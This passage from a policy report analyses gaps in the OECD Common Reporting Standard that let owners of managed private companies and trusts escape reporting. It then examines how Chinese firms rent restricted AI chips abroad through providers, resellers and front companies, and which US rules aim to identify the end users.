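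The figures are somewhat less alarming than that, because they count only people recorded as the owner of a company, the beneficiary of a trust, or the equivalent of a beneficiary in a similar arrangement. A record that named Farah as settlor of the Alder Trust or Eoin as Larkfield's managing official would not count. In 2022, some countries also did not require banks to report roles. Some of the missing 40% therefore probably did name a person, though not necessarily the one who benefits.

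The Danish figures look worse in terms of money. The percentages below are arithmetic from the study's tables for 2022.

| Where the passive entity's account was | Accounts with an owner or beneficiary, by number | The same, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Financial centres | 75% | 26% |
| Other countries | 50% | 53% |
| All countries | 60% | 30% |

Banks in financial centres did better than banks elsewhere by number of accounts, despite their reputation. The British figures have the same pattern, with 67% in financial centres and 46% elsewhere. But by value, the Danish authority lacked an owner or beneficiary for about three quarters of the passive-entity money in financial centres. The difference is probably due to a small number of very large accounts, for which an owner's name would be most useful.

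A tax authority also has to match each record to a taxpayer. Belgium could match 95% of its records overall but only 72% of those for accounts held by entities. Germany's figures were 82% and 39%. Companies have no identification number valid in every country, and a foreign bank often does not know the number a company uses at home.

The records that authorities do match can reveal unpaid tax. Britain estimated that 4% of the individuals it had matched to a report under the CRS or FATCA had declared too little foreign income for the 2018–19 tax year, and together owed about £0.3 billion. The estimate excludes owners whose companies kept them out of the reports.

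### What the peer reviews check

The Global Forum's reviewers focus mostly on reporting institutions, but they have found several weaknesses that affect controlling persons. Some jurisdictions cannot punish an account holder or controlling person who submits a false self-certification, according to the OECD's summary of the reviews. There, a director of Larkfield could falsely state that Ana lived in a country that doesn't tax her, and the authority might be unable to penalize either of them.

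The most serious problems the reviewers found concern enforcement. Many of the weaker jurisdictions checked that institutions were filing reports, for instance by comparing those that filed with lists of regulated firms, but did little to find out whether the reports were complete and accurate. Others analysed the data they received but had not yet begun to examine individual institutions' procedures and account documents.

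Neither kind of check would catch a bank that had reported the wrong person. If a bank names Eoin when Ana secretly controls the company, the report arrives on time with a valid name, tax number and date of birth. An inspector would have little chance of noticing without opening the bank's file on the company.

The OECD reports that banks in three quarters of jurisdictions have collected more tax numbers, and that nearly all records now include a date of birth. These details help a tax authority match a record to a taxpayer, but they do not show that the bank identified the right taxpayer.

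The Isle of Man has the best available ratings for both its laws and its practice, which is consistent with what Bomare and Collin found there. The reviewers judge how well a jurisdiction applies the standard, and the standard did not require the bank to report most of the money it held.

Most of the ratings for practice date from 2022, and the Global Forum has begun a second round of reviews. The OECD says in the foreword to its 2025 update that more work is needed, particularly to make sure financial institutions apply the standard effectively. The agenda for the review group's October 2026 meeting in Athens included 20 reports on individual jurisdictions, according to Dnews.

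## Rules that make banks look through investment entities

Investment entities had to report 81% of the relevant wealth at the Isle of Man bank, so a rule that made banks look through these entities could achieve more than better checks on other customers. The CRS already has one such rule, which requires banks to treat type B investment entities outside the participating jurisdictions as passive. HMRC explains in its guidance that people could otherwise avoid reporting by setting up these entities in countries that do not take part.

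### Two companies with the same owner

Suppose Ana, the Spanish resident from the Larkfield example, is the only owner of a Delaware corporation that is tax-resident in the United States. The corporation holds $2 million of shares at a bank in Mauritius, and a Swiss portfolio manager has discretion over them. That makes the corporation a type B entity outside the CRS, so the bank treats it as passive and reports Ana with the full $2 million. Spain receives that record. The corporation gets no separate record, because the United States does not receive CRS data.

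If Ana's company were in the British Virgin Islands, the same bank would not report anyone. Instead, the company, which Ana runs, would have to report her to the authority there.

Ana could not stay out of the bank's report by placing the British Virgin Islands company between herself and the Delaware corporation. Under the OECD's published answers, the bank must still find the person at the end of the ownership chain when the chain includes a financial institution. An entity's status as a financial institution ends the bank's inquiry only if that entity holds the account.

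### Why the United States counts as outside

Under the CRS, a participating jurisdiction must have an agreement to supply the full set of CRS information and must appear on a published list. The United States does not meet the first condition. It sends its FATCA partners some data about accounts at American banks, but Knobel points out that it sends nothing about the people behind a company. Noked and Marcone call it the only large economy and financial centre that does not apply the CRS.

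Each government publishes its own list, however, so no single decision applies to every bank. In their *White paper on implementation of the OECD’s Common Reporting Standard* (2015), SIFMA, AFME and ASIFMA, three trade bodies for banks and securities firms, asked the OECD to maintain a common list of present and expected members. If a government listed the United States, its banks would not have to look through American investment entities to their owners. Noked and Marcone treat the United States as outside the CRS everywhere, but a bank has to follow the list of the country it operates in.

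The trade bodies also described a gap that arises because countries make these agreements in pairs. Suppose the bank is in Mauritius, the investment entity is in country A and its owner lives in country C. If A and Mauritius have an agreement, the bank does not look through the entity to its owner. The entity reports its owner to A, but if A has no agreement with C, A does not pass the information on. Mauritius may well exchange data with C, but it has no details of the owner to send because the bank never collected them. This gap has probably narrowed as more jurisdictions have joined.

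### Where the rule stops

The next table assumes that Ana has a stake in each of four entities.

| Entity | Where its account is | Who has to report Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Type B, British Virgin Islands | Mauritius | The entity |
| Type B, United States | Mauritius | The bank |
| Type A, United States | Mauritius | Nobody |
| Type B, United States | United States | Nobody |

The third row exists because the rule does not cover type A entities, which invest for customers. Under the OECD's amended commentary, the investors in a collective fund count as its customers, so an American fund that pools many people's money is normally type A. The bank in Mauritius treats the fund as a financial institution and does not look through it to its investors. The fund has no duty to report Ana because the United States has not adopted the CRS. But a fund is probably a less convenient way to hide money than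 a company of one's own, since it involves outside investors and a manager. If Ana holds her stake through a custodian in a CRS country, the custodian reports it anyway.

In the last row, no bank in a participating jurisdiction is involved, so there is nobody for the rule to bind.

The limit in the first row is probably the most serious, because a bank must look behind a managed company in Delaware but not an identical one in the Cayman Islands.

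### What the rule costs American pension plans

The rule also applies to entities that pose little risk of tax evasion. *Clearer CRS Guidance Needed for U.S. Benefit Plans* (Quihuis, 2017) describes the rule's effect on American pension plans, which often invest in foreign funds and let outside managers invest part of their assets. Pension plans in CRS countries are generally exempt from reporting, and a fund that takes their money does not have to ask who their members are. An American plan with an outside manager may instead count as passive. There is no minimum, so giving a manager discretion over a single dollar of the plan's assets appears to be enough.

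Many American plans are trusts, and everyone with a role in a trust is a controlling person. A plan might therefore have to give each foreign fund the names of its trustees and of hundreds or thousands of beneficiaries, and update them as employees come and go. Nearly all of these people live in the United States, so the fund would report almost none of the names it collected. The OECD does not generally require tax numbers for controlling persons who live outside reportable countries, but the fund still has to identify them.

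Quihuis thinks the better reading avoids this problem. A pension plan invests on behalf of its members, so it may be a type A entity no matter who manages its assets. But the OECD's guidance did not settle what happens when an entity meets both definitions. A plan that ticks the box requiring less disclosure risks making a false statement and breaching its contract with the fund.

Quihuis proposes excluding from the passive class any pension plan that would be exempt if it were in a participating jurisdiction. FATCA already exempts foreign pension plans in this way, even if they use outside managers. Tax authorities would lose very little information. The rule would still apply to private companies, and Quihuis accepts that authorities have a use for the names behind a family office, which manages a rich family's wealth.

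The pension case shows that a rule for looking through entities needs exceptions for low-risk ones, but it is a weak argument against having the rule at all.

### Narrower definitions in three countries

Canada, the Netherlands and Luxembourg went further and excluded some managed entities from the definition of a financial institution. Noked and Marcone use all three as precedents.

| Country | Which entities it left out | Regime | Status |
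|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Those outside thirteen listed categories of regulated institution | FATCA | In the tax agency's guidance of August 2023 |
| Netherlands | Private investment entities with few owners or owners from one family, if they did not present themselves as funds or raise money from the market | FATCA and the CRS | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| Luxembourg | Managed entities that do not meet the FATF's definition of a financial institution | The CRS | In force when Noked and Marcone wrote in 2023 |

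In an example from the Canadian guidance, a man sets up a trust to hold financial assets for his family and does not offer it to the public. The trust is not a financial institution and must not tell any bank that it is one. According to SIFMA, AFME and ASIFMA, Britain treated a trust with individual trustees as a financial institution under FATCA if an investment adviser had discretion over its assets, while Canada and the Netherlands treated such a trust as passive. Under the Canadian approach, Jonas could have hired a portfolio manager for the Alder Trust without having to report for it.

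A bank can check the Canadian test fairly easily by asking which authority regulates the customer. But Noked and Marcone point out that someone could satisfy the test by setting up a closely held fund in a tax haven with lax regulation.

The Dutch test avoided that weakness because it depended on who owned the entity and whether it sought money from outsiders. Ana's company would not have counted as a financial institution however many professional managers she hired. But the Netherlands returned to the standard definition after the OECD advised that the Dutch definition of a passive entity should match the CRS. Noked and Marcone generally favour uniform rules because they cost less to follow, but think uniformity did harm here.

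Luxembourg's approach has the best basis in the text, because the CRS requires countries to read the definition of an investment entity consistently with the FATF's recommendations. The FATF defines a financial institution as anyone who carries on certain activities, such as portfolio management, as a business for customers. Its definition has no category for an entity that someone else manages. A private company that invests its owner's money has no customers, so it isn't a financial institution under that definition.

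A reasonable objection to this reading is that it leaves almost nothing in type B, and the drafters presumably meant that category to contain something. The reading requires type B entities to invest for customers as a business, but an entity that does this as its main activity is already type A. New Zealand's tax authority also cites the link to the FATF, but to bring more trustee companies into type A. So the link helps Luxembourg's case but does not settle what the definition means.

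### National definitions have a short reach

Even a well-drafted national definition has little effect on foreign companies. Under the OECD's commentary, the law of the country where an entity is resident decides whether it is a financial institution. The law of the bank's country applies only if the entity's country has no CRS rules. A Cayman company with an account in Luxembourg therefore follows the Cayman definition, and an evader can set up a company in a country that kept the broad definition.

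A note from the accounting firm PwC (2022) suggests that this happens in practice. After the Senate published its report on Brockman, PwC warned Luxembourg banks that companies could use the same device to avoid the CRS. PwC would have had much less reason for the warning if Luxembourg's definition protected the banks from their foreign customers.

PwC suggested extra checks for customers with a medium or high risk of tax fraud. The bank could ask for a memo from a reputable adviser confirming the entity's class. It could also ask for confirmation, or proof if in doubt, that the entity has filed a report naming its controlling persons. Asking for proof of the report is more useful, because a memo could correctly class Ana's company as a type B entity without showing whether the company ever reported her. PwC offered these checks as best practice, and the CRS does not require them.

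Differences between countries also burden banks. SIFMA, AFME and ASIFMA counted more than 50 points on which countries could apply the CRS differently, and said that global banks would have to adapt their systems to each variation. A definition that works in only one country still burdens banks in all of them, so it would be better to change the common text, which would apply more widely and burden banks less.

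### The OECD's different rule for crypto-assets

The OECD has written a stricter common rule, but only for crypto-assets. Its Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, published in 2023 together with the amendments to the CRS, requires exchanges and similar firms to report their customers' transactions. They do not have to report "excluded persons", such as listed companies, governments, central banks and financial institutions other than Type B investment entities. An exchange therefore has to find and report the controlling persons of a Type B investment entity, even if the entity is in a participating jurisdiction.

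Suppose Ana's company in the British Virgin Islands keeps $1 million of shares at a bank and $1 million of bitcoin at an exchange in the same country as the bank. A professional manager has discretion over all of these assets. The exchange reports Ana, but the bank reports nobody. If she moves the money from bitcoin into shares, the exchange reports the sale, but the bank does not report the new shares.

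Noked and Marcone find it unclear why the OECD closed the gap for crypto-assets but not for other assets. Part of the reason may be that the OECD was designing the crypto framework from scratch, whereas banks had spent years building systems around the existing definition. That would not justify the difference, because the risk that Ana fails to report herself is the same in both cases.

The 2023 amendments broadened the CRS definition of an investment entity by adding crypto-assets. Before, a company that held only bitcoin might have failed the income test even with a professional manager, in which case its bank would have looked for its owner. Now the company can be type B, so the bank that holds its cash does not have to look for its owner.

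Noked sent the OECD his first article on the problem in 2018 and proposed a solution during the 2022 consultation on the amendments. None of the amendments dealt with the problem.

### The proposal to give the duty to banks

Noked and Marcone want to remove unregulated, non-commercial and closely held entities from the definition of a financial institution. Most of them would then count as passive, and their banks would have to report the owners. Ideally, an investment entity would have to meet both the Canadian and Dutch tests to stay in the definition, which means having a regulator, a real investment business and a wide enough group of owners. Bomare and Collin, who studied the Isle of Man bank, would go further and have banks report every account they hold.

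The narrower proposal has a practical advantage over the present rule, because a company's form would have to agree with facts the bank already has. If the bank's anti-money-laundering file listed Ana as the sole owner, the bank would have to reject the company's claim to be a financial institution, even if the IRS had issued the company a number. The bank could also ask for evidence of regulation, which an evader would have to forge.

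For FATCA, the US Treasury could make the change without Congress. It would publish guidance on how to read its agreements with other governments, then ask those governments to sign a short memorandum accepting it. The Treasury and its partners have already signed around 40 memoranda, typically one or two pages long, on other points. The Treasury could start with places such as Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands. A government that refused could lose its agreement, and its financial institutions would then have to follow the stricter American regulations or face a 30% withholding tax on certain payments.

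The CRS has no equivalent penalty. The OECD would need its members to agree to an amendment, or it could publish a narrower interpretation of the existing words and press countries to follow it. Noked and Marcone think most countries would comply if the European Union supported the change, because they would otherwise risk being put on its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions.

If the OECD announced the change well in advance, evaders could empty their accounts before it took effect, as some company owners at the Isle of Man bank seem to have done after earlier announcements. Noked and Marcone mention a retroactive start date as one option. They also suggest that banks treat the affected accounts as predating the standard. This would spare banks some work, but the weaker rules for old accounts would then apply.

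### Would it produce two reports of the same money?

The rules stop at a financial institution mainly to avoid duplicate reports. Under Noked and Marcone's proposal, there would usually be only one report, because a company that became passive would no longer have to report its owners.

The objection is stronger if banks report everything and investment entities also keep their present duty. But the CRS already has a way to decide which of two institutions reports. In an example from the OECD's commentary, a woman holds shares in an investment fund through a custodian. The fund treats the custodian as its account holder and does not report it, because the custodian is a financial institution. Only the custodian reports the woman's shares. A similar rule could determine whether a bank or an investment entity reports first.

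The OECD also tolerates some duplication. If Ana's company in the British Virgin Islands owns the Delaware corporation, the company has to report her stake and the bank in Mauritius has to report her as a controlling person. If her company trades bitcoin, her name appears in both the company's CRS report and the exchange's report on its transactions. The OECD does limit the overlap in places, for example by letting countries excuse a firm from reporting sale proceeds under the CRS if it reports them under the crypto framework.

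Noked and Marcone consider parallel reporting, in which the entity keeps its duty to report and the bank also reports the entity's controlling persons. They think it would close the gap but cost more than changing the definition. Two reports can also be useful because the tax authority can compare them. Parallel reporting would have exposed a company that reported nobody, because Spain would have had the bank's record and no matching report from the company.

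### What a bank can know about investors

A bank can often name the owner of a private company, but it may not know who has invested in a large fund. Suppose the fund in the OECD's example keeps its portfolio at a bank in Dublin. The bank knows the fund and its manager. The fund's register lists the custodian, and only the custodian's files name the woman. To report her, the bank would need records from both the fund and the custodian, and a fund with 50,000 investors might have hundreds of custodians.

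This is a good reason not to make every bank look behind every investment entity. The reason does not apply to a company with one owner, because the bank has to identify that owner anyway. Noked and Marcone's proposal would still treat most large funds as financial institutions.

Trusts are harder because a trustee knows who received payments and the bank may not. Noked and Marcone therefore recommend parallel reporting for trusts with professional trustees. The trustee would keep reporting payments made to beneficiaries, and the bank would report the people with roles in the trust.

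They say less about tax authorities losing the records of owners below the bank's threshold, such as Clara and Daichi, when a private company becomes passive. They accept that the reports may differ but expect little difference for closely held entities. That expectation is right for a company with one owner, like Ana's, but much less so for one with four, like Larkfield.

The proposal therefore gives up some information from honest companies to get more from dishonest ones. This is probably worthwhile for a company with one or two owners, because a false or missing report hides everything. A country that wanted both could keep the company's duty to report its smaller shareholders, though this would duplicate some work.

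### Cost and the OECD's position

Noked and Marcone argue that the total cost would fall, since banks already do this work for other customers. Tax authorities would also have far fewer institutions to supervise. This is plausible, though they do not estimate the saving. Banks might still oppose the change, because they would do the extra work, including collecting declarations of tax residence, while the companies would receive the saving.

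Some evaders would find other ways to avoid reporting. A company that could no longer claim to be a financial institution might claim to be active instead. Noked and Marcone want banks to treat closely held active and passive companies alike, but they add that, according to practitioners, banks almost always ask a private company to prove that it is active. Other owners might buy property, gold or art, which the CRS does not cover. These assets are usually less convenient than a portfolio of shares, which an owner can sell in minutes.

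Pascal Saint-Amans, who led the OECD's tax work for a decade, defended the CRS in general terms after the Tax Justice Network published a list of loopholes, as reported in International Tax Review's *Saint-Amans defends OECD’s CRS despite loopholes identified by TJN*. The strongest argument for the design is that every entity in a participating jurisdiction has a legal duty to report, which its government must enforce. The CRS also requires governments to have rules against arrangements intended to avoid reporting.

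The argument holds only if governments can supervise thousands of small entities, as the Isle of Man would have to. It is also hard to reconcile with the crypto framework, where the same governments supervise the same entities but the OECD still decided that exchanges should identify the owners.

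## Chinese companies renting restricted chips through other firms

A firm that rents out compute can rely on a reseller to know the end user, much as a bank relies on an investment entity to know its owners. But the CRS requires the entity to report its owners, and American export rules had no equivalent requirement for compute until November 2026.

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China because it fears that they would speed up the development of military and surveillance systems. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, why renting the same chips fell outside the rules. The rules covered exports of goods, software and technology, and a customer in Shanghai who runs a program on a chip in Malaysia never receives the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for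 the US Commerce Department, could have set conditions on renting when it licensed chips for foreign data centres, but it had not done so. It had few powers over data centres inside the United States, because a sale between two American companies is not an export. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has extended licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Most of the rentals described here came before that rule and were lawful at the time.

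Reports about Chinese companies and restricted chips often mix three situations:

- The provider knows that its customer is Chinese, and the rental is lawful.
- The provider knows only a reseller, and the reseller has the Chinese customer.
- The Chinese user hides behind a front company, which poses as the real customer.

### Providers that know their customer

The largest documented rentals are open deals between a provider and a well-known Chinese company. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal between the internet company Tencent and a Japanese cloud provider, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report on INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance* relays another *Journal* report, about ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks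 down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* and AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) both relay *Financial Times* reports.

| Chinese company | Provider or place | Chips | Origin of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | *Wall Street Journal* |
| ByteDance | Cloud provider in Malaysia | B200 | *Wall Street Journal* |
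| Tencent | Cloud provider in Japan | 15,000 B200 | Carnegie analysis |
| Tencent | Oracle, in South-East Asia | 100,000 Nvidia chips | *Financial Times* |
| Tencent | Nscale, in Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 | *Financial Times*, unnamed sources |
| Moonshot | Facility in Thailand | Blackwell | White House statement |

American companies may not sell China Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the B200 and GB300. The White House's statement about Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, does not make clear whether the operator in Thailand knew who was using the chips, so that case may belong with the resellers or the front companies.

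In the usual arrangement, according to TechSpot, a non-Chinese operator owns and runs the data centre and a Chinese company leases capacity in it. TechSpot's unnamed sources describe a steady move abroad since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The sources mention Alibaba and ByteDance. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity under construction in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand on contracts of five to seven years.

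Chinese companies could also lawfully rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks some probably do, but there is much less information about it. He expects them to prefer other countries to the United States, because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily there.

The evidence that these rentals take place is strong, because several newspapers have reported them separately and the companies had no legal reason to hide them. The evidence for the size of any one deal is weaker, because much of it comes from anonymous sources and websites then repeat the figure without checking it. AIAIAI.FYI labels its story on Nscale, a British provider, a rumour and notes that it checked the story against one source, so the $3 billion figure in it is less certain than the fact that such rentals happen.

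A provider's knowledge of its customer also did not reach anyone else. The *Financial Times* wrote that Nscale's ties to China were more extensive than people had understood, although Nscale presumably knew its own customers. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 an American agency was still working out how Chinese companies lawfully rented Nvidia chips abroad. The CRS exemption for active companies is similar, since the bank may know the owner and still have no duty to tell a tax authority.

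Shortly before the new rule, three unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese companies were trying to reserve chip capacity abroad in case Washington restricted it, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had also begun to limit the business itself, verbally telling its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this.

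### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the cloud providers knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent on American-designed chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate covers chips for rent anywhere in the world, including those in data centres in Malaysia or Japan as well as those of American cloud companies.

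King reaches the upper figure by starting with all the chips and removing those that Chinese customers could not be renting.

| Step | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold or made for themselves from 2022 to the end of 2025 | About 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | About 16 million |
| Remove the compute that cloud companies set aside for American AI laboratories | About 11 million |
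| Adjust for Nvidia's remaining customers | About 9 million |

The 9 million is everything left for rent to customers of any nationality. Chinese companies could rent that much only if nobody else rented anything, so it is a very loose upper bound on what they rent.

The lower figure is based on rentals that journalists have reported and is about 7% of the ceiling. King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate, but the sources leave considerable doubt about that. The figure could be too low, because journalists will not have found every deal, or too high, because some reports describe capacity that providers have promised but not yet switched on. It also dates from May 2026, so it excludes deals that became known later.

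According to King, analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, ran a simulation that gave about 1 million. The two results are close, but they probably draw on many of the same press reports, so they don't independently confirm each other.

King says that even a modest share of the rentable compute could already add more than 60% to China's own supply. If this refers to the 670,000, China's own supply would be at most 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which seems to leave out smuggled chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates smuggling through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total. The same rented compute would add only about a third to that larger total of roughly 2 million.

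The median for smuggled chips happens to be almost the same as King's lower figure for rented ones, but the two figures count different chips and should be added together. Smuggled chips are in China, and their sellers broke the law. Rented chips stay abroad, and until the new rule their owners usually broke no law by renting them out.

Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful purchases and Chinese production. Adding 660,000 smuggled and between 670,000 and 1 million rented gives 2.5 to 2.9 million. This is consistent with ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates about 2.8 million from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Another ChinaTalk analyst counted chips instead and got nearly the same number, and the two analysts did not compare results until both had finished. The match is encouraging, but the paper acknowledges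 a good deal of guessing and says that both analysts could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

### Providers that know only a reseller

The best documents on resellers are the tenders that Chinese public institutions publish for what they want to buy. Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld reviewed more than 50 of them for a 2024 Reuters investigation, *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, and found that at least 11 Chinese institutions had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries instead of dealing with Amazon.

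Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon account with access to servers that used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. It got the account from Yunda Technology. Sichuan University bought access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud through another local company, although OpenAI does not offer its own services in China. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, published a plan to spend 184,000 yuan on Amazon's cloud, but a spokesperson said it had not gone ahead.

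The largest request came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100 chips each, or 4,000 chips in total. A company in Hefei won the contract in April 2024. The published document did not name the cloud provider, and Reuters could not identify it. In May the United States added the university to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, partly because the university's quantum research could help the Chinese military. If the provider knew only the Hefei company's name, it could not have connected the listing with its own chips.

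These tenders are better evidence than an unnamed source, because the buyers wrote them for other purposes and anyone could read them. But they show only what an institution wanted to buy, and the Zhejiang case suggests that it may not have gone on to buy it. They also do not show what the provider knew. Amazon may or may not have known that Yunda was buying for a university, and its statement to Reuters that it complied with all applicable American laws does not settle the question.

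Later writers have sometimes claimed more than Reuters found. Tan counts the 11 institutions as having sought access through cloud services in third countries, but the Reuters article does not report this, and the intermediaries it identifies are Chinese. The article is also two years old, and most of the amounts were small. It shows that Chinese institutions used resellers to reach American clouds, but gives little idea of how much compute reaches China this way.

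### Front companies

In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Department about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and chips that reached China through "a network of shell companies and subsidiaries" (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). The letter drew mainly on press reporting. *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (Investing.com, 2025) summarises a *New York Times* investigation from the same month, which relied on more than six current and former officials and other people, all anonymous.

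Official sources have since confirmed the inquiry. The US Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department set out a timeline in a joint statement on 17 November 2026:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible violations of export controls.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive.
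- The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announced no charges. Six days later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule's reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, and notes that the rule does not state that a diversion took place. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. One of the other six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

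Megaspeed's growth explains some of the suspicion. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings described in *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, by the news aggregator HeadTopics. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites Bloomberg's figure of at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware imported by November 2025. Crypto News Navigator, also a secondary source, reported that these imports far exceeded the use that investigators could see.

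The filings also show the limits of looking up a company in a register. They list Megaspeed's sole owner as Swiftdata, another Singapore company with the same address and the same two officers. An officer need not be an owner, as with Eoin, Larkfield's hired director. The register also recorded that the managing director left the post in November 2023, but American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. This does not prove concealment, because a chief executive does not have to be a director, but a supplier that relied on the register alone would not have known who was running its customer.

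Megaspeed may have kept its chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, which was lawful at the time. It may instead have sent them to China, which would have broken American law, or it may have done neither. Apex provided financing to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to filings that Reuters reviewed. That fits both explanations, since a large customer might help to pay for a data centre it planned to use. Malaysia is examining whether Speedmatrix exported any hardware, and its prime minister has said there is no evidence that it did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Singapore's police questioned the former chief executive and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, according to The News' *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed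 investigation*. Singapore's investigation of the company continues.

Prosecutors in Singapore have taken another case to court. Fortune (2025) reported in early 2025 that the government said it had begun a fraud investigation after an anonymous tip, independently of American export controls. At the time, the minister in charge did not link the case to any Chinese buyer. By November 2026 it involved five people and six companies. The latest charges concern Superphi and NJ Global Financial, which bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were connected with crimes by Aperia. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

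American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Department of Justice. They include three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro, one of them a co-founder (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026).

All of these court cases are about buying and moving hardware. None is a proven case of a Chinese company using a front company to rent compute from a provider who believed the front was the real user. Tan warns that anonymous shell companies could hide who is renting, but presents this as a difficulty for future rules and gives no example. Examples may be lacking because Chinese companies had little need for a front while they could rent openly. A well-hidden renter would also leave little for journalists to find. The new rule gives Chinese companies a reason to use fronts, so the past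 record is a poor guide to how common fronts will become.

### What a provider can see

A provider normally knows the name on its contract, who pays the bill, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. It can also see how heavily the customer uses the chips and which network addresses people connect from, though an address is weak evidence of where someone is. The two companies negotiate a lease of 15,000 chips for months, so the provider probably has some idea who its customer is. It may know much less about someone who rents a few chips by the hour with a payment card.

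Providers can choose to ask customers for more identity information. Nanos, Nishball and Patel could not test Bitdeer, a Singapore company, for *ClusterMAX 2.0*, their comparison of companies that rent out AI chips, because Bitdeer's identity checks stopped them from renting a single chip during the test period. They had an ordinary reason to rent, and other providers may not want to turn away customers like them.

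Cloud providers generally say they do not look at what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, but Tan notes that they technically could. If a customer split its work among several providers, each could see only its own part. American intelligence agencies can require cloud companies in the United States to hand over information about foreigners abroad, but they would find it much harder to get information from an independent operator in Malaysia or Thailand.

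Chip makers know less about who is using their chips than the providers that rent them out. Nvidia sells to server makers, who sell to data centres directly or through other firms. After suspicions of smuggling, Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in South-East Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune's account of a report in *The Information*. Nvidia also now requires tracking for providers in the region that want to become official partners, Tom's Hardware reports. Such a check can show that a server is still in Johor, but not who is renting it.

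When a provider sells compute through a reseller, most of its information is about the reseller, including its company details, payments and total compute use. The provider does not have the names, addresses or payments of the reseller's customers unless the contract requires the reseller to pass them on, and some of those customers may be resellers too. The Luxembourg custodian knew just as little about the Vienna bank's customers, but the bank had identified and reported them, whereas a compute reseller may have done neither.

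The provider may still learn something from how the chips are used. If 2,000 chips run at full load for six weeks on what looks like a single job, someone renting through the reseller is probably training a model. The provider could ask the reseller who it is, but the reseller may not answer truthfully if it could lose the customer.

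## Rules to identify the end user of rented compute

American officials have tried several ways to get resellers and the providers that supply them to identify the end user. Two of the five measures below were in force at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Who has to find out about whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers, about foreign customers and their owners | No final rule seems to have followed |
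| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Exporters, about the owners of their customers | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chip-export rule, January 2026 | Chinese buyers of certain chips, about their own customers and remote users | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody directly; it would let the government control remote access | Passed the House, not the Senate |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres, about customers and their customers | In force since 19 November 2026 |

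### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) looks most like the CRS, because it would have required American firms that rent out infrastructure such as servers and chips to identify both their customers and the people behind those customers. It began with an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, aimed at foreigners who use American cloud services for cyberattacks. President Biden extended the idea to foreign resellers in October 2023.

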